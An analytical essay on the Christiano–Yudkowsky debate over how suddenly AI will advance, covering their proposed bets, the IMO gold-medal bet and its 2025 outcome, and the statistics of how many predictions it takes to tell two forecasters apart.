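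Christiano preferred to forecast revenue or task scores directly. For example, he guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that this value would grow by something like 2x a year rather than 10x. More exactly, he gave about a 60% chance that most of its growth, counted in doublings, would come in years when its value less than tripled. This is a good question to bet on because it directly measures how sudden the growth is, and either man could have lost.

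Yudkowsky distrusted money as a measure. Google gives translation away, competitors can drive the price of a valuable product down to almost nothing, and regulators can keep such a product off the market. He thought the number of people using translation might well jump without any jump in profit. They would have had to agree on a yearly estimate of what translation is worth to its users, including those who pay nothing, to settle Christiano's question.

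Task scores also pose a problem, because whoever picks the tasks can influence whether progress looks like a jump. One commenter cited early results from BIG-bench, a collection of about 200 text tasks. The average score rose slowly with model size up to about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and much faster after that. Another commenter answered that contributors may have favored tasks that small models fail and bigger ones are just starting to solve, which would produce the same pattern.

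Christiano predicted that no measure people were already tracking would jump (Christiano et al.). He expected Yudkowsky to point to some new application that nobody had considered, and he expected to reply that it wasn't very valuable. Agreeing on a measure beforehand doesn't help with an application that nobody has thought of yet.

### A bet that pays out at the end of the world

In early 2022 Christiano offered a bet on economic growth, giving a chance of more than 25% to four consecutive years before 2045 with real growth above 10% a year. Both men would have to find the accounting plausible, and the growth would have to come from automation rather than something like recovery after a pandemic. Four such years would make the economy at least 46% larger, compared with about 13% at today's rate of 3%. The two disagree here because Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on trend until the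 world ends abruptly.

It was hard to define how Yudkowsky could win. Christiano proposed to pay him once the end looked too near for four years of fast growth to fit in, for example if output rose 50% in one year after rising less than 10% the year before. He admitted that paying somebody right before the end on rather arbitrary conditions was unsatisfying. Dropping the 2045 deadline would have raised Christiano's probability but made it even harder for Yudkowsky to collect. With the deadline, however, Yudkowsky would also win if AI was merely disappointing, which would not be evidence for jumps.

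In a bet on whether the world will survive, the person who expects it to survive can pay at the start, and the other repays him with interest if it does. But onlookers still learn who was right only when it is too late to use the knowledge, and both men cared more about the onlookers than the money. Yudkowsky wanted to be able to tell people "SEE!" while there were still a year or two left. Christiano also cared about the last six months, though he thought matters would probably be clear by then without a bet.

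The same difficulty spoiled a question about the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. They considered whether an AI would prove it before world output grew by a sustained 7% a year. Christiano gave this one chance in three and supposed that Yudkowsky would give it over 90%. Yudkowsky said he was confident only that the growth would not come before the end of the world. He put the chance of a proof before the end at perhaps 40% if the end came within five years or so, and 65% if it came later. So he gave a large probability to the world ending before either event, in which case nobody could collect on a bet. Christiano later added that a proof would not surprise him much, because he expected 7% growth to come late in AI's development, leaving plenty of time for a proof first.

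### Forecasts about Nvidia, Tesla and translation

Christiano said he would very often lose to somebody who knew a subject better. In September 2021 he had already made the kind of forecast he meant, predicting that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would do worse than other companies exposed to AI because competitors such as Google would reduce its large profit margin. He was happy to compare it with TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. Yudkowsky made no counter-prediction but said that readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market.

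Christiano and Yudkowsky set no time period for the forecast. By the end of 2024, Nvidia's shares had risen about sixfold, while TSMC's had less than doubled. This counts a little against Christiano's general view, since he was relying on competition to erode a lead. Yudkowsky had remarked that Nvidia's margin didn't seem to fit that view. But Christiano had said he didn't really know the details of the area, and a gradualist who knew the chip business might have made the opposite forecast.

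On 4 November Yudkowsky asked for forecasts about 2024, starting with whether he could hire an artist who spoke no English and talk to them through a translation program. Christiano answered quickly and warned that his numbers would be easy to beat.

| Subject | Forecast, November 2021 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation quality | Real-time text about as good as a better-than-average bilingual person typing fast | Roughly right for major languages, but with no agreed test |
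| Translation in video calls | Not part of the standard experience | Doubtful: Zoom and Google Meet offered translated captions on paid plans |
| Translation price | About 1 cent a word | Much cheaper with general-purpose language models |
| Tesla | 1 in 3 chance of full self-driving | No: drivers still had to supervise |
| Waymo, if Tesla failed | 10% chance of serving about half of big US cities | No: open to the public in only a few cities |

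He also thought that Tesla would probably be worth more than $3 trillion if it succeeded. Since it didn't, that forecast was never tested.

Only the car forecasts had probabilities attached. Christiano gave 60% (two-thirds times 90%) to the actual outcome, in which neither Tesla nor Waymo succeeded on that scale. That is respectable for a quick guess, but Yudkowsky gave no probabilities, so we can't calculate a Bayes factor. Even the car forecasts needed a better resolution rule, because Tesla was by then selling a product called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". And neither man's view of AGI implies much about when Tesla would solve driving, so an engineer at Waymo could have forecast this better than either of them without having any opinion about sudden jumps.

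Translation is more relevant, because they had argued about how it would improve. Christiano expected Google to lead by following what he called a boring recipe of training a big language model, adding translation exercises, and then refining it on a smaller set of good examples. Yudkowsky guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worked on translation worldwide, and that most of them were applying existing techniques rather than looking for new ideas. He thought GPT-3 understood language so well that it must be close to translating well too, and that people could fail to notice this for a long time. Christiano replied that if Yudkowsky expected a new idea to destroy Google's research lead in AGI, he should give a higher probability to the same thing happening in translation.

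By 2024, general-purpose chatbots from OpenAI and other companies translated well. Christiano can point out that they were big language models from a crowded field, and Yudkowsky that they came from outside the teams whose job was translation. To choose between these readings, the two would have had to agree in 2021 on whether the relevant field was translation or language models.

### Arguing about the past instead

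After an hour of discussion, Yudkowsky proposed looking for disagreements about the past instead. Past events are concrete, nobody has to wait for the outcome, and people can often look up more detail than either side already knows. Christiano agreed, but was nervous about letting Yudkowsky choose what to "predict", because the person who knew more history would have a large advantage.

Christiano and Yudkowsky went back to human evolution. Yudkowsky imagined an investor in faster cheetahs, who would have seen no reason to copy anything from early humans, because humans did not outrun cheetahs until they could build cars, very late in their history. He suggested that AGI might likewise be useless for making profitable robots until shortly before it took over the world. Christiano answered that the important question is when AI starts replacing the people who design the robots, which he expected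 to happen years before any takeover. They then discussed whether a human brain in an elephant's body would beat an elephant. This settled nothing, but it showed that they disagree more about AI doing research than about AI doing ordinary work. Yudkowsky found the exercise more interesting than talking about the future, and perhaps more productive.

An earlier exchange about the past had made more progress, because the answer was a number Christiano had not yet looked up. He had said he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on computing. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, had done so when it appeared. Christiano thought it probably had not, at least compared with the other leading designs. He then checked the translation results in the original paper and read them as a gain of about 100x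 for English to German and nearer 10x for English to French. He said he was surprised, and that gains this large were evidence against his view.

This took a few minutes and tested Christiano's view more than any of his forecasts about 2024 did. But Yudkowsky picked the transformer because everybody knew it had been important, and important innovations are more likely than typical ones to show big gains. He also advised having somebody check the 100x figure, since surprising claims in papers are often wrong. A fairer test would draw innovations at random from a list and have both men write down probabilities before opening the papers.

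The two tried something similar with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Christiano predicted that DeepMind had used a lot of people compared with other teams in the field. Yudkowsky guessed that about 20 deep-learning researchers had worked on it, compared with one to three on the best earlier effort. Both expected a large ratio, so looking it up would not have favored either view.

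### Whether a wide view constrains expectations

A critic who posts as TurnTrout later complained that Christiano had tried to get Yudkowsky to bet and had secured almost no bets. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called this unfair. He argued that an eventual outcome can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. For example, people could use physics to predict that a probe would one day reach the Moon without knowing what rockets would be able to do in five years. Bensinger said that Yudkowsky had repeatedly proposed a suitable bet, in which Christiano would list many specific predictions of smooth progress and Yudkowsky would bet against the list as a whole.

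TurnTrout answered that under this proposal Christiano would take all the risk, while Yudkowsky judged him by a standard only Yudkowsky knew. TurnTrout would have liked the proposal better if it had included resolution rules and scored both men. He suspected that Yudkowsky's view implied either no near-term predictions beyond the obvious ones or only predictions that were hard to bet on. He contrasted this with a theory of his own. When an experiment seemed to contradict it, he dropped it at once, and he returned to it only after noticing that he had read the data backward.

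TurnTrout is right about the missing numbers, but the bet that Bensinger described would have tested whether progress is as predictable as Christiano thinks. Suppose Christiano had published 20 predictions at 80% each. He would have expected about 16 to come true. Someone who thinks the future is less predictable would have expected fewer, perhaps 13, and wouldn't have needed an opinion on any single prediction to say so. If 16 or more had come true, that would have been some evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that progress is jerky. It would have been much weaker evidence against his forecast of how it all ends, because he too allows for years of ordinary progress first.

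## The bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad

The one clear disagreement that Christiano and Yudkowsky found was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to write proofs for three problems. Each proof is worth up to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. According to Epoch AI (2025), a research organization that tracks AI progress, roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold. Gold required full marks on five problems in seven of the ten contests before 2025, and on only four in the other three. Both men thought an AI was unlikely to win gold by 2025, but Yudkowsky gave it twice the probability that Christiano did. In July 2025 two companies announced that their models had won gold.

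### How the two men reached their numbers

In an online exchange in November 2021, Yudkowsky suggested that automated theorem proving might suddenly start improving much faster. The existing algorithms looked odd to him, and he suspected that the field was missing one idea, as computer Go had been before AlphaGo. He said he would not be surprised at all by shocking headlines in 2023 and an IMO gold medal in 2024.

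Christiano answered that he gave gold in 2024 about a 1% chance. He had no graph to extrapolate from, because the record of theorem proving was too short. After thinking a little more, but still without looking at any IMO problems, he raised his estimate to maybe 2%, and he gave less than 4% for gold by the end of 2025.

A commenter pointed out that Metaculus put the chance of gold by 2025 at about 8%. Yudkowsky replied that his own probability was at least 16%, and that he would have to look into the subject before saying how much higher. He later described this as seeing a forecast, thinking "lol wut", and doubling it.

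Christiano had been at the IMO in 2008 and was relying on his memory of it, so he went back to recent papers. He found that he had underestimated how often four solved problems are enough for gold. He then considered how a very impressive automated prover would have done in each of the ten contests from 2011 to 2020. Gold looked unlikely in four of those years and tough but possible in four more, and he could imagine a machine winning it in the other two, 2011 and 2015. A company with promising early results could also keep trying every year until it got an easy paper. Christiano wrote that he felt bad about his 4% and deserved to lose some points for it, and he settled on 8%.

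The reading raised Christiano's forecast from 4% to 8%. Since Yudkowsky's was 16%, a gold medal would now be one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky instead of two. In a 2025 comment on a prediction market about the bet, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano pointed out that the change had nothing to do with AI, because he had seen no new AI results that week. He blamed his low first guesses on a habit of overrating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field, and on Yudkowsky having picked the item he disagreed with most. He thought that this habit and a wish to be consistent had also kept his final number too low.

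### The terms of February 2022

When OpenAI announced a program that had solved two IMO problems, Christiano (2022) set the terms of the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest could get gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to meet the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, a public call for an AI that could win gold. The Grand Challenge also required the AI to be open source, but neither man cared about that.

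They staked credibility instead of money. Christiano asked Yudkowsky by email whether he wanted to go above 16%, and then treated the figure as exact. The credit follows from the two probabilities:

- If an AI won gold, 0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2, or 1 bit for Yudkowsky.
- If no AI did, 0.92 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.10, or about 1/8 of a bit for Christiano.

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four contests. He was surer of this than of his forecast about gold, because a machine might win gold in a year when four or five of the problems happened to suit machines. He decided in advance that problem 6 would count as the hardest, unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (counting and arranging things). In those cases problem 3 would count instead. Combinatorics problems tend to need a new idea, whereas a computer can often solve geometry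 problems by routine calculation.

Readers criticized the 4% for opposite reasons. One, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, thought the hardest problem was much further out of reach than gold. He said a program built for the purpose could have scored 35 points on the 2015 paper without coming close to solving problem 6. Another reader thought the hardest problem might be easier than gold. For example, a machine with the right algebra routine could have proved problem 3 of the 2005 paper in one line. Christiano accepted that both risks were real and that his rule was imperfect. Yudkowsky gave no probability for the hardest problem, so nobody can compare the accuracy of the two men's forecasts on it.

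Christiano then wrote down how an AI winning gold would change his views. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard (very sudden) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would also take it as a sign that his error bars were too narrow in general. If an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, he would change his views in the same direction, but by less. He gave about a 20% chance to a silver or bronze, which would not change his views or earn Yudkowsky any credit.

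Christiano's figures imply separate probabilities of a gold with and without a hard takeoff, which he didn't state. A gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% if it were about 2.3 times as likely when a hard takeoff is coming as when one isn't. Since he gave gold an 8% chance overall, this means he gave it about 13% in the first case and 6% in the second. By the same arithmetic, four contests without a gold should have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 28%.

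### Silver in 2024 and gold in 2025

Google DeepMind came close in July 2024 with two specialized programs. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 solves geometry problems. Together they solved problems 1, 2, 4 and 6. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) gives their score as 28 points, a silver medal and one point below that year's cutoff for gold. The programs also worked for several days on problems that students get hours to solve, so even one more point would not have won Yudkowsky the bet.

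AlphaProof solved problem 6, which hardly any of the human contestants had solved, but this did not count as Christiano's 4% event. Problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, which is one of the two exceptions in his rule, so problem 3 counted instead, and the programs failed to solve it. The exception worked as Christiano intended. Epoch AI describes AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 as a long, tedious case-by-case analysis, unlike any of the seven solutions in the organizers' guide.

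A year later, the results came from large language models that wrote proofs in ordinary language. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points. According to the announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medalists chosen by OpenAI graded each proof and had to agree on the score.

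Two days later, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of its Gemini Deep Think model had solved the same five problems and also scored 35 points. This time the IMO's own coordinators had graded the solutions, and the contest's president confirmed the score. DeepMind had given the model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints about IMO questions. The gold cutoff in 2025 was 35, so either model would have missed gold with one point fewer.

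Neither model solved problem 6, the one that counted. No exception applied, because problem 6 was combinatorics and problem 3 was number theory. Nobody had announced a success at the 2022 or 2023 contest either, so the event to which Christiano had given 4% did not occur. If Yudkowsky had given it 12%, for example, Christiano would have regained about an eighth of a bit.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned against reading too much into results whose methods the companies had not disclosed beforehand. He imagined, in remarks that *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes, a team leader who lets six students work together, submits only their best answer to each problem, and quietly withdraws the team if it does badly. Christiano had addressed much of this in his comment on Manifold shortly before the contest. He would allow an AI to write many candidate proofs if it chose one itself, but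 would not allow a company to run a hundred full attempts and report the best. If a hundred companies tried separately, a success by any of them would count. He expected companies to grade their own work, and planned to accept any grading that looked defensible.

DeepMind's result was a gold medal by those rules. The IMO vouched for its score, though only DeepMind could vouch for how long the model had run. OpenAI's result probably qualified too, but that judgment depends more on the company's own claims.

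### "Before the contest" or "by the end of 2025"

The two men had worded the bet differently. Christiano's version required an AI built before the contest it entered. Yudkowsky had spoken in 2021 of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", which an AI could demonstrate on past IMO problems that it had not trained on. A model finished in December 2025 might therefore meet Yudkowsky's version but not Christiano's.

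Traders on the prediction market Manifold had argued about this for months. One said that if OpenAI's o3-mini model got gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them, the two men should consider the bet settled, at least in spirit. Another replied that o3-mini had not existed before that contest. Christiano then told them that he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

In his longer comment, Christiano gave about 10% to a version in which an AI had until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 paper. That would have reduced Yudkowsky's credit for a gold from 1 bit to about 0.7. A version that allowed any past contest at any time is quite close to what Yudkowsky had written in 2021, but Christiano dismissed it as "obviously not what we had in mind" and said he would have given it a much higher probability. He had a better case when he said that Yudkowsky never corrected the February 2022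 terms.

The difference didn't matter in the end. Both companies said they had met the time limit, and they announced their results within a week of the contest, the period for which Christiano had promised them the benefit of the doubt about late adjustments. An AI that won gold in July 2025 also had the capability by the end of 2025.

Before the contest, Yudkowsky said on Manifold that he expected he and Christiano would work out how the debate had settled, and that he hoped they would write it up. The market was to resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A reader later commented under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that it had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". This account is second-hand, and the reader didn't say whether Christiano changed his probabilities as he had promised.

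*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* calls the outcome not very clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and none did. That is too generous to him. He gave gold a separate probability and staked separate credit on it, and AIs won gold, so Yudkowsky won the bit. The unsolved problem affects only how much Christiano should change his other views.

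### A jump or one more step

Greg Burnham's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (Epoch AI, 2025) argues that the gold medals were a small step forward, mostly in reliability. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. A rating of 5 is easy by IMO standards, and 50 is brutal.

| Problem in 2025 | Field | Difficulty | Solved by the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
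| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

The 2025 exam was unusual in having five problems with difficulty ratings of 25 or below and a sixth that reached 50. Since 2000, only one other contest has had five problems rated that low, and only two other problems have reached 50. AI systems had already solved harder problems than the first five. AlphaProof solved one rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already publicly available, solved problem 3 of the 2025 exam when outside evaluators gave it four tries. Burnham was impressed that the new models got five proofs right with a single submission each and no logical gaps.

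Because of the gap in difficulty, the contest also could hardly have detected a jump. A system that could barely solve problems rated 25 and one that could solve nearly everything up to 45 would both have scored 35 points. Burnham accepts this and says that failing on problem 6 rules out only extremely rapid progress.

His forecasts from before the contest complicate the claim that little had changed. He gave AlphaProof, or Google's best system of that type, a 70% chance of gold. But he gave only a 5% chance to a language model solving problem 3 or problem 6, or finding a really creative solution. Gold that year required solving five of the six problems, and so at least one of those two. His forecasts therefore implied at most a 5% chance that a language model would win gold, and two language models did.

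Burnham explained that problem 3 was unusually easy. More than 15% of the human contestants solved it, the highest share for any problem 3 in ten years. He also wrote that language models had improved at proofs sooner than he had expected. His explanation is a good one, because the difficulty ratings were Chen's rather than his own and he had warned in advance that medals are a fickle measure. Still, his case resembles the dispute over Go, in which an advance looked large or small depending on the scale. The gold was ordinary on Chen's scale, even though Burnham had given it a one-in-twenty chance.

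Nobody can calculate how many years ahead of trend the gold medals came, because there was no trend in IMO scores in 2021 and there were only two useful results by 2025, 28 points in several days and then 35 in nine hours. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes a different series from OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who listed four mathematics tests, ending with the IMO, on which top humans need about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes per problem. Wei chose the tests after the result and attached no dates to them, so the series can't show whether the last step came early, even though it looks like steady tenfold progress.

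Yudkowsky can point to how the results arrived. He had imagined shocking headlines followed by gold a year later, and this happened, one year later than in his example. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that a small team had pursued an idea few people believed in, and that the result surprised many of the company's own researchers. Wei recalled in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that when he joined OpenAI, he thought gold was really unlikely in 2025. This sounds like a thinly staffed project inside a rich field, where Yudkowsky expects decisive advances to come from.

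On balance, though, the 2025 result looks more like a crowded field's next step than a jump by one group. If one clever idea had made the difference, OpenAI should have been alone. DeepMind reached the same score at the same contest by what Brown called a somewhat different approach. Harmonic, a much smaller company whose model writes formal proofs, solved the same five problems. A professor at UCLA claimed to get gold from the existing Gemini 2.5 Pro with no further training, by organizing its attempts better, although Epoch AI notes that nobody had independently checked this. Christiano expects this pattern in a crowded field, with several groups reaching the same result by different routes within weeks. Their identical scores do exaggerate how close they were, because the exam had no problem with a difficulty rating between 25 and 50 to separate them.

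### When AI arrives and how suddenly

Even if Yudkowsky's 16% was the better forecast, the reason may have been that AI was moving faster than Christiano thought, and not that it was moving in jumps. An invented example separates the two. Suppose an onlooker in 2022 considers four possible worlds equally likely, and gives gold by 2025 these chances:

| | Smooth progress | Jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI comes early | 30% | 30% |
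| Powerful AI comes late | 3% | 10% |

After a gold medal, this onlooker should raise the probability of early AI from 50% to 82%, but the probability of jumps only from 50% to 55%. Gold by a fixed date is mostly evidence of fast progress, and a gradualist who expected fast progress could easily have predicted it.

Some of the people on Yudkowsky's side in 2022 seem to have reasoned this way. One commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* agreed with him but thought their reasons differed, and guessed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. Another had no theory about jumps but gave 30% on a hunch that the task would prove easier than most people thought. Christiano said the first comment made him uneasy about the bet, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to be defending an unusual opinion. In 2025, before the contest, he acknowledged that the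 pace of public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

His planned update on hard takeoff therefore looks too large. Going from 30% to 50% takes about 1.2 bits of evidence, slightly more than going from 25% to 40% on AI by 2040. Yet in the same post he listed things the bet hardly tested, including most of what he and Yudkowsky disagree about. It was weak evidence about extrapolating trends, because there was no trend. It was also weak evidence about smooth progress in crowded or economically important fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving and it wasn't worth much money.

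Christiano's reason for the update on suddenness was that a win would suggest that engineering effort, rather than slow, smooth scaling, sets the pace. OpenAI attributed its result to general-purpose training and to much more computing while the model thinks. It also claimed new techniques, but this approach is closer to scaling than a specialized theorem prover, which Christiano had worried about most, would have been. So his reason applies less well to the gold that happened than to the one he had imagined.

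In 2021 Christiano had suggested a side bet that would have better tested whether AI progress comes suddenly. If an AI won gold, he gave only a 20% chance that it would solve all six problems. He supposed that Yudkowsky, who might expect AI to go straight past human level, would give at least 50%. Christiano left this bet out of the February terms. With those numbers, an AI solving five of the six problems would have gained Christiano about 0.7 bits, cancelling most of what he lost on the gold. But the 50% was Christiano's guess, and Yudkowsky might well have named a lower number.

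Christiano had first written that if two experts had equal weight and Yudkowsky won, Yudkowsky should get twice Christiano's weight. Another commenter found this far too strong, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and would have multiplied Yudkowsky's weight by about 1.05, or 0.07 bits. Christiano largely agreed and moved the sentence to a footnote. He said the bet compared what he and Yudkowsky each came up with in a few hours of thinking, while onlookers want to know whose model of AI is right.

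The objection is sound. The Bayes factor between the two forecasts is 2, but it applies to the two views of AI only to the extent that the forecasts came from those views. Yudkowsky had doubled a number from Metaculus, and Christiano had combined memories of 2008 with a look through ten old papers. If Christiano had spent a week on the subject, he might have forecast 16% too and remained just as much of a gradualist.

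## How many predictions it takes to tell two forecasters apart

The Olympiad bet left Yudkowsky one bit ahead of Christiano, which is too little to change many minds about AI. Odds of 20 to 1, or about 4.3 bits, would be more persuasive. The number of questions needed to reach those odds depends mostly on how far apart the two forecasters' probabilities are. For questions like the Olympiad one, it is about a hundred.

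### Five surprising events

Suppose a gradualist gives each of a series of surprising events a 5% chance and a jump forecaster gives each a 20% chance, as in the batch of questions Christiano proposed. Suppose too that the events are independent.

When an event fails to happen, the gradualist has given that outcome 95% and the jump forecaster 80%. The gradualist gains a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.80 = 1.19, or 0.248 bits. When an event happens, the jump forecaster gains a factor of 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4, or 2 bits. Because the events are independent, the factors multiply. After five questions they give:

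- No event: 1.19 five times over, or about 2.4 in the gradualist's favor.
- One event: 4 divided by 1.19 four times, or about 2.0 in the jump forecaster's favor.
- Two events: 16 divided by 1.19 three times, or about 9.6 in the jump forecaster's favor.

The gradualist can get at most 2.4 from a batch of five predictions, and he may get that by luck. If the true chance of each event is 20%, there is still about a one-in-three chance that none of the five happens.

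The two forecasters stay level if the 2-bit gains from events that happen cancel the 0.248-bit gains from events that don't. If f is the share of events that happen, this means 2f = 0.248(1 − f), so f is about 11%. If a smaller share happens, the gradualist comes out ahead in the long run.

If 5% is the right probability, the gradualist gains 0.248 bits on 95% of questions and loses 2 bits on the other 5%, an average gain of 0.14 bits per question. If 20% is right, the jump forecaster gains 2 bits on 20% of questions and loses 0.248 bits on the rest, an average gain of 0.20 bits. Odds of 20 to 1 take 4.3 bits, so the gradualist would need roughly 32 questions to reach them and the jump forecaster roughly 21.

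Luck matters a lot even over 32 questions. If the gradualist is right, he has only a 52% chance of being at least 20 to 1 ahead by then, and there is a 7% chance that four or more events happen and the jump forecaster leads. It takes 63 questions to raise the gradualist's chance of reaching 20 to 1 to 90%.

The number of questions needed also depends on the onlooker's starting opinion. Someone who starts at 10 to 1 for the gradualist needs a Bayes factor of 200 to reach 20 to 1 for the jump forecaster. That takes about 38 questions on average, if 20% is the right probability.

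### The general formula

Let p be the right probability and q the other forecaster's. The average evidence per question, in bits, is

D(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Each term is the chance of an outcome multiplied by the number of bits it contributes. The total, D, is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise, so a forecaster with the right probabilities gains on average against one whose probabilities differ. The number of questions needed is roughly log₂(desired odds)/D.

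| The two probabilities | Bits per question if the lower is right | Bits per question if the higher is right | Questions for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 0.0045 | 0.0056 | 960 or 765 |
| 8% and 16% | 0.041 | 0.050 | 106 or 87 |
| 4% and 12% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 76 or 54 |
| 5% and 20% | 0.14 | 0.20 | 32 or 21 |
| 30% and 60% | 0.27 | 0.28 | 16 |
| 25% and 75% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 5 or 6 |

In three of these pairs one probability is double the other, yet the number of questions needed ranges from 16 to 960. Rare events take more questions because they usually don't happen, and when they don't, a forecaster who said 1% scores only slightly better than one who said 2%. The far tail of a forecast of a quantity is hard to check for the same reason. When discussing bets on economic growth, Christiano guessed that he and Yudkowsky would learn more from disagreements about more likely events.

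Questions that one forecaster put at 25% and the other at 75% would have settled the disagreement fastest, but Yudkowsky expected it to be very hard to find any event within five years that he thought 75% likely and Christiano thought 25% likely. He said it wasn't even easy to find events more than 75% likely that weren't obvious to everybody.

Halving the gap between two forecasters' probabilities also roughly quadruples the number of questions needed to tell them apart. If one says 8% and the other says 16%, and 8% is right, it takes 106 questions. If they say 10% and 14%, and 10% is right, it takes about 410.

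Christiano did a small calculation of this kind during the 2021 exchange, before he revised his Olympiad forecast. He imagined eight bets on events to which he gave a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gave 12%. He said he would gain a factor of 2 if all eight went his way, and Yudkowsky would gain a factor of about 1.5 if one did not. The first figure is right, since (0.96 ÷ 0.88)⁸ is 2.0. The second should be 1.6, because only seven of the bets go Christiano's way in that case. Even eight such bets would prove little, and he and Yudkowsky ended up with one.

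### Why the real number is higher

These counts assume independent events, but AI results often share a cause. A new training method might lift four benchmarks at once. Suppose the jump forecaster gave each of the four jumps a 20% chance and the gradualist gave each 5%. Multiplying the factors as if the jumps were independent would favor the jump forecaster by 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256. If the four benchmarks always jump together, they are a single event, and the correct factor is 4. In a year when none of them jumps, the same mistake would favor the gradualist by a factor of about 2 instead of 1.19.

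Even weak correlations between events make a set of questions less informative. If every pair of events in a set of n has a correlation of r, the set is worth only n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent events for estimating how often such events happen. With a correlation of 0.1, 32 questions are worth about 8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth fewer than 10. Adding more benchmarks for the same year therefore soon stops helping, so the questions have to cover different years and different parts of the field.

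Forecasters can multiply their probabilities correctly, even when the questions are related, if they answer the questions in order and revise their numbers after each result. The product is then the probability of the whole sequence. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) sets up its comparison this way, letting each forecast depend on all earlier outcomes and on the rival's earlier forecasts. The forecasters would still need more questions, because once the first benchmark jumps, both would raise their probabilities for the other three, and those results would then add little evidence.

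The choice of questions can also decide the result. Suppose half the possible questions about AI concern quiet areas, where surprising events have a 5% chance, and half concern lively ones, where they have a 20% chance. On a random sample, a forecaster who always says 5% and one who always says 20% would finish nearly level. But if the 5% forecaster picks only questions from quiet areas, he will be 20 to 1 ahead after about 32 questions, which would show only that he can tell which areas are quiet.

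Christiano acknowledged a version of this problem. He said that it matters a lot which problems the labs plan to attempt, and that he was trying to leave out anything he knew about their plans, though Yudkowsky had no particular reason to trust him to do so. Letting the opponent pick the questions, as Christiano repeatedly offered, removes this suspicion but biases the test in the opponent's favor. A win on those questions is therefore stronger evidence than the Bayes factor suggests, and a loss is weaker evidence.

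Forecasters also change their minds between questions. If the jump forecaster lowers their probability from 20% to 10% after a few quiet results, the evidence per question falls from 0.14 bits to 0.024, and a gradualist whose 5% is correct would need about 180 further questions to gain another factor of 20. Forecasters can even change their minds before any result comes in. When Christiano gave an Olympiad gold in 2024 a 1% chance, Yudkowsky said that hearing the number had probably shifted his considered view somewhat toward Christiano's. He proposed comparing the estimates each had made before hearing the other's, which is the right procedure for testing two theories. If onlookers only want to know whom to listen to next year, a forecaster should get credit for learning from a rival.

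Forecasters also need time to learn. An earlier paper, *On comparison of experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017), argued that a test with an early deadline may be decided while a forecaster with the right kind of model is still estimating its parameters. It therefore studied a test that depends only on forecasts made in the long run. That is reasonable for daily weather forecasts, but questions about AI jumps may come only a few times a year.

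### Keeping score with money

Gamblers can reproduce the Bayes factor by betting a set fraction of their wealth. In 1956 John Kelly of Bell Labs published a rule for choosing the fraction that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose the gradualist and the jump forecaster each have 100 units and trade tickets that pay 1 unit if an event happens. Because their wealth is equal, they agree on a price of 0.125, halfway between their probabilities. Under Kelly's rule, the jump forecaster spends 8.6 units on tickets and the gradualist stakes 60 units against them.

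| | Gradualist | Jump forecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| If it happens | 40 | 160 | 4 for the jump forecaster |
| If it does not | 108.6 | 91.4 | 1.19 for the gradualist |

The ratios of the bettors' fortunes are the Bayes factors from the five-question example. After each outcome, a bettor's wealth is multiplied by his own probability for that outcome divided by the market's, and the market's probability cancels when one fortune is divided by the other. In the next round, the price moves slightly toward the richer bettor's probability. After five questions with no event, the gradualist has 140.5 units and the jump forecaster has 59.5, a ratio of 2.4. If the ratio reached 20 to 1, the loser would have about 9.5 units left.

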